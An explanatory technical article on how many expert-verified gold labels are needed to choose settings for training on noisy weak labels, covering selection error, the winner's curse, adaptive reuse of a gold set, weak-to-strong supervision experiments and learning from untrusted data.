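# How much trusted gold-labeled data is needed to tune robust training

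## What a gold set is and what it can be used for

A gold set is a small collection of examples whose labels experts have verified. It usually accompanies a much larger collection with weak labels, which are cheap but may be wrong, and which come from hand-written rules, non-experts or a less capable model. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives fraud detection as a typical case. Banks generate automatic fraud alerts in huge volumes, and expert investigators can verify only a small fraction of them. The trusted fraction is the share of gold examples among all training examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) assume in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* that it is far below one.

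Robust training is any method meant to learn the true task from such data despite the wrong labels. Every such method has settings to choose: the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), the stopping time, and often the strength of a penalty that restrains the model. The stopping time alone can matter a great deal. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for an idealised network with plenty of data, that training which stops early can fit all the correctly labeled training examples and none of the mislabeled ones. Running the same method longer on the same data can lose that advantage and produce a model that copies the labeler. The practical questions are how many gold labels it takes to choose the settings well, and whether choosing settings is the best use of those labels.

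Invariance methods, such as the one in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), are for data that has misleading patterns even where the labels are right. If most photographs of cows show green pasture, for example, the method penalizes reliance on the pasture, and the user has to set the strength of the penalty. Group-robust methods, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, are for models that do well on average but badly on some subgroup. They minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

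### Why weak labels are a poor guide to the settings

The usual way to choose settings is to hold out some labeled examples (the validation set), train one model per setting on the rest, and keep the model that scores highest on the validation set. If the validation labels are weak, they contain the same kind of mistakes as the training labels, so a model that has learned those mistakes scores higher for repeating them.

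Suppose a bank holds out 1,000 card payments with labels from a fraud rule. The rule mislabels 200 of them, all legitimate purchases by traveling customers, as fraud. Model A, from a long training run, has more or less learned the rule, while Model B, from a shorter run, has learned what fraud looks like. The models do equally well on the 800 correctly labeled payments and differ only on the other 200.

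| | True answers on the 800 correctly labeled payments | True answers on the 200 mislabeled payments | True accuracy | Score on the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 770 | 10 | 78% | 96% |
| Model B | 770 | 180 | 95% | 79% |

Anyone who chooses by the weak labels picks model A and loses 17 points of true accuracy. More weak labels would not help, because even with a million held-out payments of the same kind, the scores would still be about 96% for A and 79% for B, only with less random error. On fifty gold-labeled payments, A would on average get about 39 right and B 47 or 48.

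The algebra is short. Let e be the share of mislabeled examples, a the model's true accuracy on the correctly labeled ones, and b its true accuracy on the mislabeled ones. With two classes,

true accuracy = (1 − e)a + eb

weak score = (1 − e)a + e(1 − b)

so every true answer on a mislabeled example lowers the weak score by exactly as much as it raises the true accuracy. Such reversals also occur outside invented examples: *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes one between two image classifiers.

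The example does rely on the rule's mistakes having a pattern that a model can learn. If the same 200 mistakes fell on payments at random, the weak labels would rank the two models correctly. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the exact relation for noise that replaces a label with each of the other classes equally often. With c classes and a noise rate of η,

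error on noisy labels = true error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

With two classes and 20% noise, the factor is 0.6. Model A's true error of 22% becomes 33.2% and model B's 5% becomes 23%, so B still has the lower error, but by about 10 points instead of 17. However, Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise has such a guarantee. For any other kind, there is some task and some set of candidate models for which choosing by noisy labels gives the wrong model.

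Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from a weaker assumption and reach a more favorable conclusion, that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing settings. They assume that the chance of a label error can depend on the true class but on nothing else about the example, and that the correct label stays more likely than any single wrong one. Under these conditions, a perfect classifier gets the highest possible score on the noisy labels, and any classifier that scores close to that maximum must be close to perfect.

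That conclusion seems too strong when the choice is between imperfect models, as it usually is. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the labels are wrong for 40% of the first class and none of the second. A perfect model scores 80% on these labels. A model that errs on 10% of all examples, all in the second class, scores 70%. A model that errs on 30% of all examples, all in the first class, scores higher, at 74%, although its true accuracy is 20 points lower. This noise satisfies both assumptions that Chen and colleagues make.

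Toner and Storkey still recommend using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training a neural network. They base this on experiments, not on the theorem, and require the true class to remain the most likely label at every input. Independent non-experts may well meet this condition, since a majority of them can be right about an example that some get wrong. A fixed rule, or a weaker model that always gives the same answer to the same input, fails the condition wherever it is wrong, because it gives that input the same wrong label every time. Such rules and models are two of the most common sources of weak labels, and the case for skipping the gold set is weakest for them. *crowd-hpo* (2025) also points to a lack of research on tuning with noisy labels from crowd workers.

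### Selection, correction, direct training and the final test

In selection, gold labels are used only to choose between settings, never to train the model. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes the stopping time among these settings, so a method that checks a gold set after every pass through the data is using gold labels even if it trains only on weak ones. The number of gold labels needed depends on how many settings are compared and how much their accuracies differ. A few dozen will usually separate 95% from 78%, but separating 95% from 94% takes far more. The size of the weak dataset hardly matters. Five hundred gold labels measure a model's accuracy equally well alongside 50,000 weak labels or five million, so the gold labels needed for selection are better stated as a count than as a fraction of the data.

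Correction uses gold labels to estimate how the weak labels err, then adjusts the labels or the training loss to compensate. Gold loss correction, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, does this with a corruption matrix, a table that gives the probability of each weak label for each true class. The number of gold labels needed grows with the number of classes. Each row of the table must sum to one, so K classes leave K(K − 1) free entries, or 2 for fraud against no fraud, 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. A thousand gold labels, spread evenly, give 100 examples per row with ten classes but only 10 with a hundred. Even with unlimited gold labels, the table can't show how errors vary within a class. In the fraud example, it would record how often the rule marks a legitimate payment as fraud, but not that travelers make nearly all of the wrongly marked payments.

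Direct training puts the gold examples into the training data, alone or together with the weak ones. How many it takes depends on how hard the task is and how much the model already knows. A network that starts from random weights must learn the whole task from its labels, whereas a large pretrained model may only need to learn which of its existing abilities are wanted. Zhu and colleagues object to the other uses of gold data on the grounds that anyone who has clean labels for validation could have trained on them. Validation and training compete for examples even when all labels are correct. *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (2022) notes that a small validation set gives a high-variance estimate of test performance, while a large one takes examples away from training.

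Some methods fall between these uses. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) describes a family of methods that optimize hyperparameters on a small clean set. An inner loop trains the model on the noisy data, and an outer loop changes the hyperparameters to improve the model's performance on the clean data. With three hyperparameters, this is selection. But some versions learn a separate weight for every weakly labeled example, so a few hundred gold labels may be used to set many thousands of weights. That is much closer to fitting a model to the gold set than to selection, so estimates of how many labels are needed for selection no longer apply.

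An unbiased estimate of the finished model's accuracy needs gold labels that no earlier step has used. The setting that scores best on a set of gold labels wins partly by luck, so its score on those labels is too high on average (the winner's curse). Labels already used for correction or training are also unsuitable. The number of fresh labels needed depends only on how precise the estimate should be. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, 400 labels give a margin of about three percentage points either way. People budgeting for a gold set tend to leave these labels out, though they are needed to tell whether any of the other uses worked.

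### Weak-to-strong training

Much of the recent interest in these questions comes from AI alignment, where the worry is that people will have to supervise models that know more than they do. Human labels would then be the weak labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this with present models, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, and let it label fresh examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
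2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its performance is the ceiling, the level that the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor reaches 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. If a better stopping time brings the student to 81%, the PGR rises to 0.7. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, a small error in measuring accuracy on a small gold set becomes a large error in the PGR. With a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling at 90%, for example, each point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.2.

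A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of zero, but it would get a perfect score on held-out weak labels, as in the fraud example. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on the weak labels should lead to this kind of imitation. They measured how much a student could gain by stopping at its best point on the true labels, but they call this "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method, because the situation they want to simulate has no true labels. Since they looked at true labels while developing their methods, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of that work.

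The research group EleutherAI repeated the design with open models and split its data by purpose. True labels train the supervisor, and the supervisor's labels train the student. Another batch of the supervisor's labels determines when the student stops training, and true labels not used elsewhere are kept for the final test. True labels therefore never influence the student directly. A gold set for selection would replace only the batch that determines when training stops. EleutherAI also argues that even if a model happens to generalize in the right direction, somebody has to verify this with a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. It is hard to say where such a signal could come from when the model knows more than its supervisors. One approach, called sandwiching, is to experiment on tasks where experts still know more than both the model and its supervisors.

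### The question in measurable form

Regret is the performance lost by choosing an imperfect setting. It equals the true performance of the best setting on the list minus that of the chosen setting, averaged over the possible gold sets. If the best setting would give 81% and a choice based on 100 gold labels gives 79% on average, the regret is two points. The number of gold labels needed is then the smallest number that keeps regret below a tolerable level, such as one point. Choosing a setting with weak labels, or at random, provides a baseline for zero gold labels.

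Selection can have low regret and still be a worse use of the gold labels than training. The best of these settings reaches 81%, so if training on the same 100 gold labels gives a model with 84%, training is the better use even when selection has no regret. The comparison therefore has to hold the number of gold labels fixed and compare the true performance of the selected model with that of a model trained on those labels, either alone or after training on the weak ones. The better use may change as the number of gold labels grows, for example from 20 to 2,000.

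## Statistical theory: how many gold labels it takes to choose between settings

A model's score on a gold set depends partly on which examples happen to be in it. Suppose the model's true accuracy is p and experts label n examples picked at random. Each example then works like a coin flip that comes up "correct" with probability p. One such flip has a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of n independent flips has a standard error of

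SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an accuracy of 80% and 100 gold labels, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four points. About 95% of gold sets give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, here between 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, so 400 labels reduce it to two points and 1,600 to one.

The formula is valid only for independent examples, and Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how far off it can be otherwise. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Allowing for this made the standard error three times as large, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A bank has the same problem if its investigators check ten payments from each of ten customers instead of one payment from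 each of a hundred.

Some of the noise can also come from the model, because a language model that samples its answers may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaging over several tries removes part of this noise without any expert labor. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two tries per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half.

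### Comparing two settings on the same labels

Selection depends only on the difference between scores. If one model has a true accuracy of 80% and another 78%, and each is scored on its own 100 gold labels, the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.1²), or about 5.8 points. If both are scored on the same 100 labels, much of the error cancels, because an unusually hard set of examples lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends this paired comparison because it gives a more precise result without extra labels.

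How much cancels depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Call that share of examples q, and call the true gap in accuracy g. On each example, the difference between the models is +1, −1 or 0. Its average is g and its average square is q, so its variance is q − g² and

SE of the difference = √((q − g²)/n)

Suppose q is 10% and g is two points, so that the better model alone is right on 6% of examples and the worse model alone on 4%. With 100 shared labels the standard error is 3.2 points. The true gap is only 0.63 standard errors, and by the normal approximation the worse model gets chosen about 26% of the time. (It is strictly ahead on about 21% of gold sets. Another 10% or so are ties, and a coin toss gets half of those wrong.) To bring the error rate down to 5%, the gap has to be 1.645 standard errors, which takes

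n = 1.645² × (q − g²)/g² ≈ 670 labels

The same formula gives the following numbers of labels for other pairs of models, always for a 5% chance of choosing the worse one.

| Exactly one model is right on | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 2 points | True gap of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of examples | 1,350 | 340 | 80 |
| 10% of examples | 2,700 | 670 | 170 |
| 20% of examples | 5,400 | 1,350 | 340 |

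These numbers are for reliably picking the better model, which is a stricter goal than keeping expected regret low. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies how firms choose between the options in a randomized experiment. With two options, expected regret is the gap between them multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse one. In the example, that is 2 × 0.26, or about half a point. So 100 labels are enough to keep expected regret below one point, even though choosing with them gives the wrong model about a quarter of the time.

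The expected regret would not be much larger for other gaps. It is the probability of choosing the worse setting multiplied by the gap, and that probability falls as the gap grows. The product is largest when the gap is about 0.75 standard errors, where the expected regret is 0.17 standard errors, or 0.54 points if the standard error is 3.2 points.

To compare two models, experts also need to label only the examples on which the models disagree, because where the answers match, the correct label can't affect the difference between their scores. In the example with 670 labels, someone could run both models on 670 unlabeled examples and, if there are only two classes, send experts just the 67 or so on which the answers differ. The share of examples that need labels rises as more settings are compared, because all the models agree on fewer examples. Labels for the disagreements alone also can't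 measure either model's accuracy, and a setting added later will disagree with the others on new examples, which will need labels too.

### A guarantee for any list of settings

The calculation for two models requires a guess at how often they disagree, but Hoeffding's inequality does not. For one model scored on n independent labels, the probability that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²), whatever the true accuracy is.

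To cover k settings, add up their k chances of failure (this is called a union bound). If every score is within e/2 of the truth, then the winner can't be more than e worse than the best setting, since at most its own score is e/2 too high and the best setting's score e/2 too low. Putting t = e/2 and asking that the total chance of failure be at most d gives

n ≥ (2/e²) ln(2k/d)

With 20 settings, a regret of at most five points and a failure probability of 5%, this is 800 × ln(800), or about 5,350 labels. The tolerated regret matters far more than the number of settings. Increasing the number of settings to 200 raises the requirement only to about 7,200 labels, while lowering the tolerated regret to one point with 20 settings raises it to about 134,000.

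Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, used the same inequality to criticize how researchers in their field tuned and compared models. Semi-supervised methods learn from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, but researchers often tuned them on a validation set several times larger than the labeled training set. On SVHN, a standard set of digit images, many papers trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000. Oliver and colleagues calculated that estimating one model's error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labels. The methods they compared often differed by one point or less.

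They also tested this by training a model with each of five methods on 1,000 SVHN labels and scoring all of them on random validation sets of various sizes. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation labels, but not with 100, which they considered a realistic number. Even when they paired the scores at that size, by taking each method's difference from one reference method on the same validation set, the differences varied more between validation sets than the methods truly differed. They concluded that model selection may not be feasible with validation sets of realistic size.

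The same experiment is more encouraging when measured by regret. The five methods had test errors between 5.35% and 7.62%, so picking one at random would give an error on average 0.9 points higher than the best. The methods were hard to rank largely because their errors were so close. Settings within a method can differ by much more, and a small validation set may well help in choosing between them. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) responds to Oliver and colleagues on this point with experiments on four medical datasets. Tuning on realistically small validation sets substantially raised validation performance, and test performance rose with it.

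Hoeffding's inequality requires so many labels because it covers the worst case. It assumes that each score is as noisy as that of a model with 50% accuracy, that settings share no sampling error, and that both absolute scores must be accurate, although only their difference matters. With Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, the same guarantee for 20 settings takes about 550 labels instead of 5,350 if no setting disagrees with the best one on more than 10% of examples.

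### The winner's curse

The size of the winner's curse depends on the number of settings and on how much of each score's error is not shared with the others. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and for any two of them exactly one is right on 10% of examples. On 100 gold labels, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.2 points, as before. Part of each score's error is common to all 20 settings, and the rest is specific to that setting, with a standard deviation of 3.2/√2, or 2.2 points.

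The largest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The average is 0.56 for two errors, 1.16 for five and 2.51 for a hundred, and for k errors it never exceeds √(2 ln k). The winner will therefore score about 84.2%, an optimism of 4.2 points. The regret is zero because all 20 settings are equally good.

Optimism compares the winning score with the best setting on the list. The person who deploys the winner usually wants to know something slightly different, namely how far the score overstates the winner's own accuracy. Berman and colleagues show that this is simply the sum of the two:

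winning score − winner's true accuracy = optimism + regret

An error affects the choice of setting only if it changes how the settings rank. If a bank reports 84% to its board when the true figure is 80%, the report is wrong, but the bank may still have chosen the best setting.

The normal approximation is inaccurate for small gold sets and very accurate models, because no score can exceed 100%. With eight gold labels and a true accuracy of 98%, the winning score can be at most two points too high.

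### Eight configurations and 64 labels

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, worked out how large the curse can get and then measured it. Let V be the sum of the variances of the k scores. The expected largest error is at most c√V, and the best possible constant c depends on how the errors hang together:

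- √((k − 1)/k) if they can depend on each other in any way, which was already known
- (k − 1)/k if no two of them are negatively correlated
- √((k − 1)/(2k)) if they are independent

For eight settings, the constants are 0.94, 0.88 and 0.66. The same upper bound applies to optimism and to regret. The smallest constant is for independent errors. Giving each setting its own gold labels would make the errors independent, but with a fixed number of labels, each setting would get an eighth of them and each variance would be eight times as large.

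For the measurements, they needed candidates whose true performance they knew. They ran one seven-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in eight configurations, switching three things on or off: random sampling of its answers, worked examples in the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning. They scored every configuration on every question of four benchmarks and treated the average over all questions as the truth. They did the same with small classifiers, up to 16 at a time, on five further pools. Then they drew small sets of questions at random, picked the winner on each set, and compared it with the truth. They did this 20,000 times for each of 448 combinations of pool, number of candidates, number of questions and design.

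One of them is close to the situation of someone with a small gold set. It uses the eight configurations on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, with 64 labeled questions in total.

| | Labels per configuration | Optimism | Regret | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All configurations on the same questions | 64 | 3.09 points | 0.44 points | 14.86 points |
| Separate questions for each | 8 | 18.87 points | 2.54 points | 31.78 points |

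With shared questions, the winning score overstated the winner's accuracy by about 3.5 points, yet choosing that setting lost less than half a point of accuracy relative to the best one. Across all nine pools, regret at this budget ranged from 0.16 to 0.92 points. With eight settings and 64 labels, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that regret is at most 42 points, with 95% probability. Lowering that bound to 0.44 points would take about 600,000 labels.

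The two figures measure different things, since 0.44 is an average and the guarantee has to hold in 95% of cases, but most of the discrepancy has other causes. Shared questions cancel the errors that all configurations have in common. Confusing two configurations that are close does little harm, and 64 questions will usually distinguish two that are far apart. The worst case needs a pool in which neither holds. In the constructions that push regret up to the ceiling, each inferior setting falls short of the best by almost exactly as much as its luckiest score could make up, so nearly every mistake causes as much regret as it can.

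Shared questions gave less optimism than separate questions in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge, typically by a factor of about five. But with 64 questions and eight candidates, separate questions gave slightly lower regret in six of the nine pools. These six include every pool of very accurate candidates, where several candidates will often get all eight of their questions right. Ties probably decide much of the outcome there, so these small differences are weak evidence about which design is better at choosing.

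Regret is also low when the candidates perform about equally well. One pool consists of the same classifier trained from different random seeds, and the eight seeds in the comparison differ by at most 1.1 points, so regret could not have exceeded 1.1 points whichever seed was chosen.

A poor choice may lose more accuracy among settings for robust training than among eight ways of prompting one model. A setting that lets the model copy the weak labeler can be many points worse than one that prevents it, and successful settings may be rare. Suppose a list has one setting with 80% accuracy and 19 with 70%, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 30% of examples. With 64 shared labels, the good setting is chosen only about 59% of the time, because any of the other 19 can score higher by chance. The expected regret is then about four points, roughly nine times the figure for MMLU-Pro.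 The optimism would be under two points, so a small winner's curse does not show that the choice was good.

Differences that show up on few examples cause a similar problem. If two models differ only on one payment in a hundred, a random set of 64 payments contains none of those payments 53% of the time. Choosing the worse model can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, but it matters a lot for a criterion like worst-group accuracy, which is also noisier because it uses only the gold labels from one group.

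Viakhirev and colleagues also trained or ran each candidate only once. Their regret therefore excludes the noise from retraining, which affects anyone who picks a learning rate on the gold set and then trains the final model again. It also excludes errors in the gold labels.

### What the remedies cost

Most remedies for the winner's curse correct the reported number but leave the choice unchanged or make it slightly worse. The simplest is a second holdout, which means choosing the setting on one part of the gold set and measuring the winner on the rest. This makes the measurement unbiased but leaves fewer labels for choosing. In the earlier example with a two-point gap, using only 50 of the 100 labels for selection raises the chance of a wrong choice from 26% to 33% and the expected regret from 0.53 to 0.65 points. That loss is small, and the larger problem is that the remaining 50 labels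 measure the winner's accuracy with a standard error of almost six points.

The second holdout needs true labels. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that choose a policy using a predictive model and then evaluate it with a second model trained on separate data. The split does not help if both models err in the same direction. In the paper's simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no policy could beat random assignment by design, but the usual evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. A second holdout with weak labels from the same fraud rule would have the same problem. If there is a finite list of settings and each is scored by a plain average over gold labels, the scores are unbiased and splitting works as intended.

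Cross-fitting gets more out of the same labels by selecting on the first half and measuring on the second, then swapping the halves and averaging the two measurements. Nested cross-validation extends this to more parts. With 100 gold labels in five parts, one would choose a setting on 80 labels, score it on the other 20, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. All 100 labels then contribute to the measurement, and no setting is tested on labels used to choose it. Viakhirev and colleagues credit Varma and Simon (2006) with showing that this removes the bias. They add that Cawley and Talbot (2010) found the bias to be comparable in size to the differences between learning algorithms, so it is large enough to reverse a comparison.

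Nested cross-validation is normally slow because every model has to be retrained for every fold. When gold labels are used only for selection, the candidate models don't need retraining because they learn from weak labels, so only the choice has to be repeated. The result is the average accuracy of settings chosen with 80 labels, which may differ slightly from the accuracy of the one setting chosen with all 100.

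Berman and colleagues compared these and other corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. To minimize regret, they recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages over all the data. For an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance, cross-fitting did best when the options were nearly equal, and the uncorrected score was good enough when they were far apart, meaning a gap of at least 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes. A two-point accuracy gap near 80% is only 0.05 standard deviations, so most tuning falls in the range where a correction is worthwhile. However, their options had separate participants, so their numbers don't carry over to settings that share a gold set.

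A confidence interval for the winner has to allow for all the settings that could have won. The traditional Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of settings. For one model with 80% accuracy and 100 labels, a 95% interval extends 7.8 points either way. For the winner among 20 such models, it extends about 12 points, and narrowing it to 7.8 would take 2.4 times as many labels.

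Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, improve on this with the zoom correction, which allows for error mainly in settings that scored close enough to the top to have won by luck. If the winner scores far above the rest, its confidence interval is as narrow as if only one model had been tested. The correction is valid however the scores depend on one another, so it suits settings scored on the same gold set. It can also list the candidates that might truly be the best. On one ranking of chatbots from the website Chatbot Arena, the traditional method left two candidates and the zoom correction left one.

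With a small gold set, the correction may not improve on Bonferroni. When the dependence between the scores is unknown, the lower end of the interval is the same as Bonferroni's unless some setting scores more than four Bonferroni margins (48 points with 20 settings and 100 labels) below the winner. If the joint distribution of the errors is known or can be estimated well, the correction can use it, and Zrnic and Fithian say the improvement can be significant when errors are highly correlated.

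Shortening the list of settings requires no extra labels. Going from 20 settings to five lowers the expected maximum from 1.87 to 1.16 standard deviations. Achieving the same reduction with more data would take 2.6 times as many labels. The decision about which settings to drop has to be based on something other than the gold set, such as experience with similar tasks, and it makes the result worse if one of the dropped settings was much better than the rest.

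### Repeated rounds on one gold set

The guarantee for k settings assumes that the list was complete before anyone looked at the gold labels. In practice, people usually try some settings, look at the scores, and use them to pick the next settings. Later choices therefore depend on this particular gold set, and after enough rounds the settings can overfit it.

An extreme case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 100 models guess at random on 100 gold labels from two equally common classes. Their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard error of five points. If we reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%, each model then agrees with the gold labels about 54% of the time. These small advantages add up, so a majority vote of all 100 models scores about 79% on the gold set, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Without feedback, the best of 101 random guessers would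 score only about 62%, so using the scores once raises the overestimate from about 12 points to 29.

The union bound requires more labels when settings are chosen adaptively than when they are fixed in advance. Ten rounds with ten settings each are 100 settings, and if all of them are fixed in advance, about 6,600 labels guarantee a regret of at most five points with 95% probability. If the winner of each round determines the next ten settings, the bound has to cover all of the roughly 11 billion settings that could have come up, which raises the requirement to about 21,500 labels. The number of labels in this bound grows with the logarithm of the number of settings when the list is fixed, but in proportion to the number of rounds when each round depends on the last.

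Checking the gold set after every pass through the training data is much less harmful, as long as the schedule is fixed beforehand. Using 20 settings and 50 passes gives 1,000 candidates, which raises the Hoeffding requirement from 5,350 labels to about 8,500. This overstates the increase, because models from neighboring passes are nearly identical and their scores rise and fall together.

Viakhirev and colleagues mention two algorithms that make a holdout last longer, one by Dwork and colleagues (2015) and one by Blum and Hardt (2015). Both restrict what each round reveals about the holdout. Someone tuning by hand can do something similar by checking only whether a new score beats the old best by a clear margin. The alternative is to set aside fresh gold labels for later rounds, which divides an already small set.

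The best-known evidence on whether ordinary tuning overfits a test set is reassuring. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but Viakhirev and colleagues report that overfitting to the old test sets did not explain the drop. The old test sets contain 10,000 images or more, however. A gold set of 100 labels has ten times the standard error of one with 10,000, so chance can inflate the best setting's score far more in each round of tuning.

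## Learning theory: what gold labels add to a large untrusted dataset

The numbers so far apply to choosing from an existing list of settings. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that untrusted data can itself supply a list of candidate answers, even when most of the data is worthless. Gold labels are then needed only to choose from that list.

In their semi-verified model, a learner has n data points. An unknown fraction α of them is honest, meaning they are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including forgeries by someone who has seen the honest points. The learner also has k gold points, which are known to come from that distribution.

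Without gold points, the learner may be unable to identify the right answer once α falls to one half. Suppose the honest points scatter around an unknown mean, and a forger adds equally many points that scatter in the same way around a different mean. The learner cannot tell from the data which half is real, however many points there are, but it could report both means. List-decodable learning, which Charikar and colleagues credit to Balcan and colleagues (2008), allows the learner to return a short list of answers like this, as long as at least one of them is accurate.

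### From untrusted data to a short list

The list can be short because each candidate answer must fit enough of the data. If a fifth of the data is honest, the true answer fits that fifth, and the data can contain at most five separate groups of that size. Forged points that resemble the honest ones do little harm, and those that would shift the answer a lot look different and end up in another group.

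The algorithm has five steps:

1. Give every data point its own copy of the model's parameters and fit each copy to its own point. A penalty keeps all the copies inside a small ellipse, so forged points can affect the honest copies only by changing the shape of the ellipse.
2. For each point, find the average of at least αn/2 copies that fits this point best. An honest point has many others like it, so such an average should fit it nearly as well as its own copy does.
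3. Reduce the weight of each point in proportion to how much worse the average fits.
4. Repeat until the ellipse is small enough.
5. Cluster the copies, run the procedure again within each cluster, and report one candidate per cluster.

For estimating a mean, the list has on the order of 1/α candidates. At least one of them is within about σ√(ln(2/α)/α) of the true mean, where σ is a bound on the standard deviation of the honest data in any direction. With α = 0.2, this distance is 3.4σ times the theorem's unspecified constant.

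Suppose that 10,000 points form five equally large clusters, one of them honest, and that the clusters lie far apart compared with their width. A single gold point is then enough to identify the honest cluster. A yes-or-no label carries less information. If the five candidates are classifiers, and each wrong one matches a random gold label half the time, the chance that at least one of the four wrong candidates matches all k gold labels is at most 4/2^k. Seven gold labels bring this below 5%, and 11 are enough for a list of 100 candidates. Charikar and colleagues informally state the general rule that about log m gold points are enough for m candidates. This is the same logarithmic growth as in the Hoeffding bound, and distinguishing candidates that are close in accuracy again takes far more labels.

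Direct training needs many more gold points in high dimensions. The mean of k gold points has an error of about σ√(d/k) if the data varies equally in all d directions. With 10,000 dimensions and ten gold points, this is 32σ. Reducing the error to 3.4σ would take about 870 gold points, if we ignore the unspecified constant. With enough gold points, direct training is still better, because its error keeps shrinking as gold points are added, while the guarantee for the list does not improve with more untrusted data.

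All this depends on the honest data being compact. If it varied widely in some direction, forged points could go undetected there. The list theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which rises at least quadratically away from its single minimum, as squared error does in mean estimation. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single gold point can be enough even without strong convexity if the loss depends on each data point only through one weighted sum of its features, but the remaining error can be large. They call the bound for their linear classification example "essentially vacuous", because a model that always answers 50% would satisfy it. This is a serious limitation here, since most weak labels are for classification.

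### Crowds in which most workers are unreliable

There is a stronger result for yes-or-no labels by Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*. They consider n items and a crowd in which each worker answers r randomly chosen ones. A fraction α of the workers is good, which means that each of their answers is wrong with probability at most p, independently of the others. The rest may collude. A gold set gives the true answers for k random items. With enough workers, the crowd's answers and the gold set together determine all but a small share ε of the true answers, provided that

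α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each worker answers ten items and good workers make no errors, slightly more than one good worker in 1,024 is enough. If good workers err 10% of the time, it takes one good worker in 357.

The condition comes from counting patterns of answers. There are 2^r ways to answer r yes-or-no items. Good workers alone give the correct pattern with a frequency of at least α(1 − p)^r, which the condition makes larger than 1/2^r. The frequencies of all patterns sum to one, so for every group of r items, at least one pattern has a frequency of 1/2^r or less and can't be correct. If α is at or below the threshold, the other workers can make all patterns equally common, and the crowd's answers then contain no information.

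The role of the gold labels is easiest to see with r = 2. Suppose we know that the answers to a pair of items are not "yes, no". Then a yes for the first item implies a yes for the second, and a no for the second implies a no for the first. In every pair, each item has one answer that would determine the other item's answer. So each item has an "informative" answer, one that would determine the answers to at least half of the other items. The learner first guesses that no item has its informative answer and checks this against gold labels. If the guess is wrong for more than 5% of the items, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 checks. If the guess fails on an item, that item has its informative answer, which gives the learner the answers to at least half of the others. The learner then repeats this with the remaining items. Each round needs 59 checks, regardless of the number of items.

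For general r, the number of gold labels is on the order of 2^(2r) × ln(1/δ)/ε, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. A smaller honest fraction α requires a larger r, and therefore more gold labels. Suppose good workers make no errors. If a fifth of the workers are good, r must be 3, so the factor 2^(2r) is 64. If only one in a hundred is good, r must be 7 and the factor is 16,384. A slower method needs only on the order of (r ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε gold labels. With r = 7 and both ε and δ at 5%, this is about 480, again times an unspecified constant.

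However, the theorem requires on the order of n^r workers, or about a billion for 1,000 items with r = 3. The gold set also can't guarantee perfect answers. Suppose the crowd's answers establish only that at most one item's true answer is "no". Finding that item, or confirming that there is none, would take about as many gold labels as there are items.

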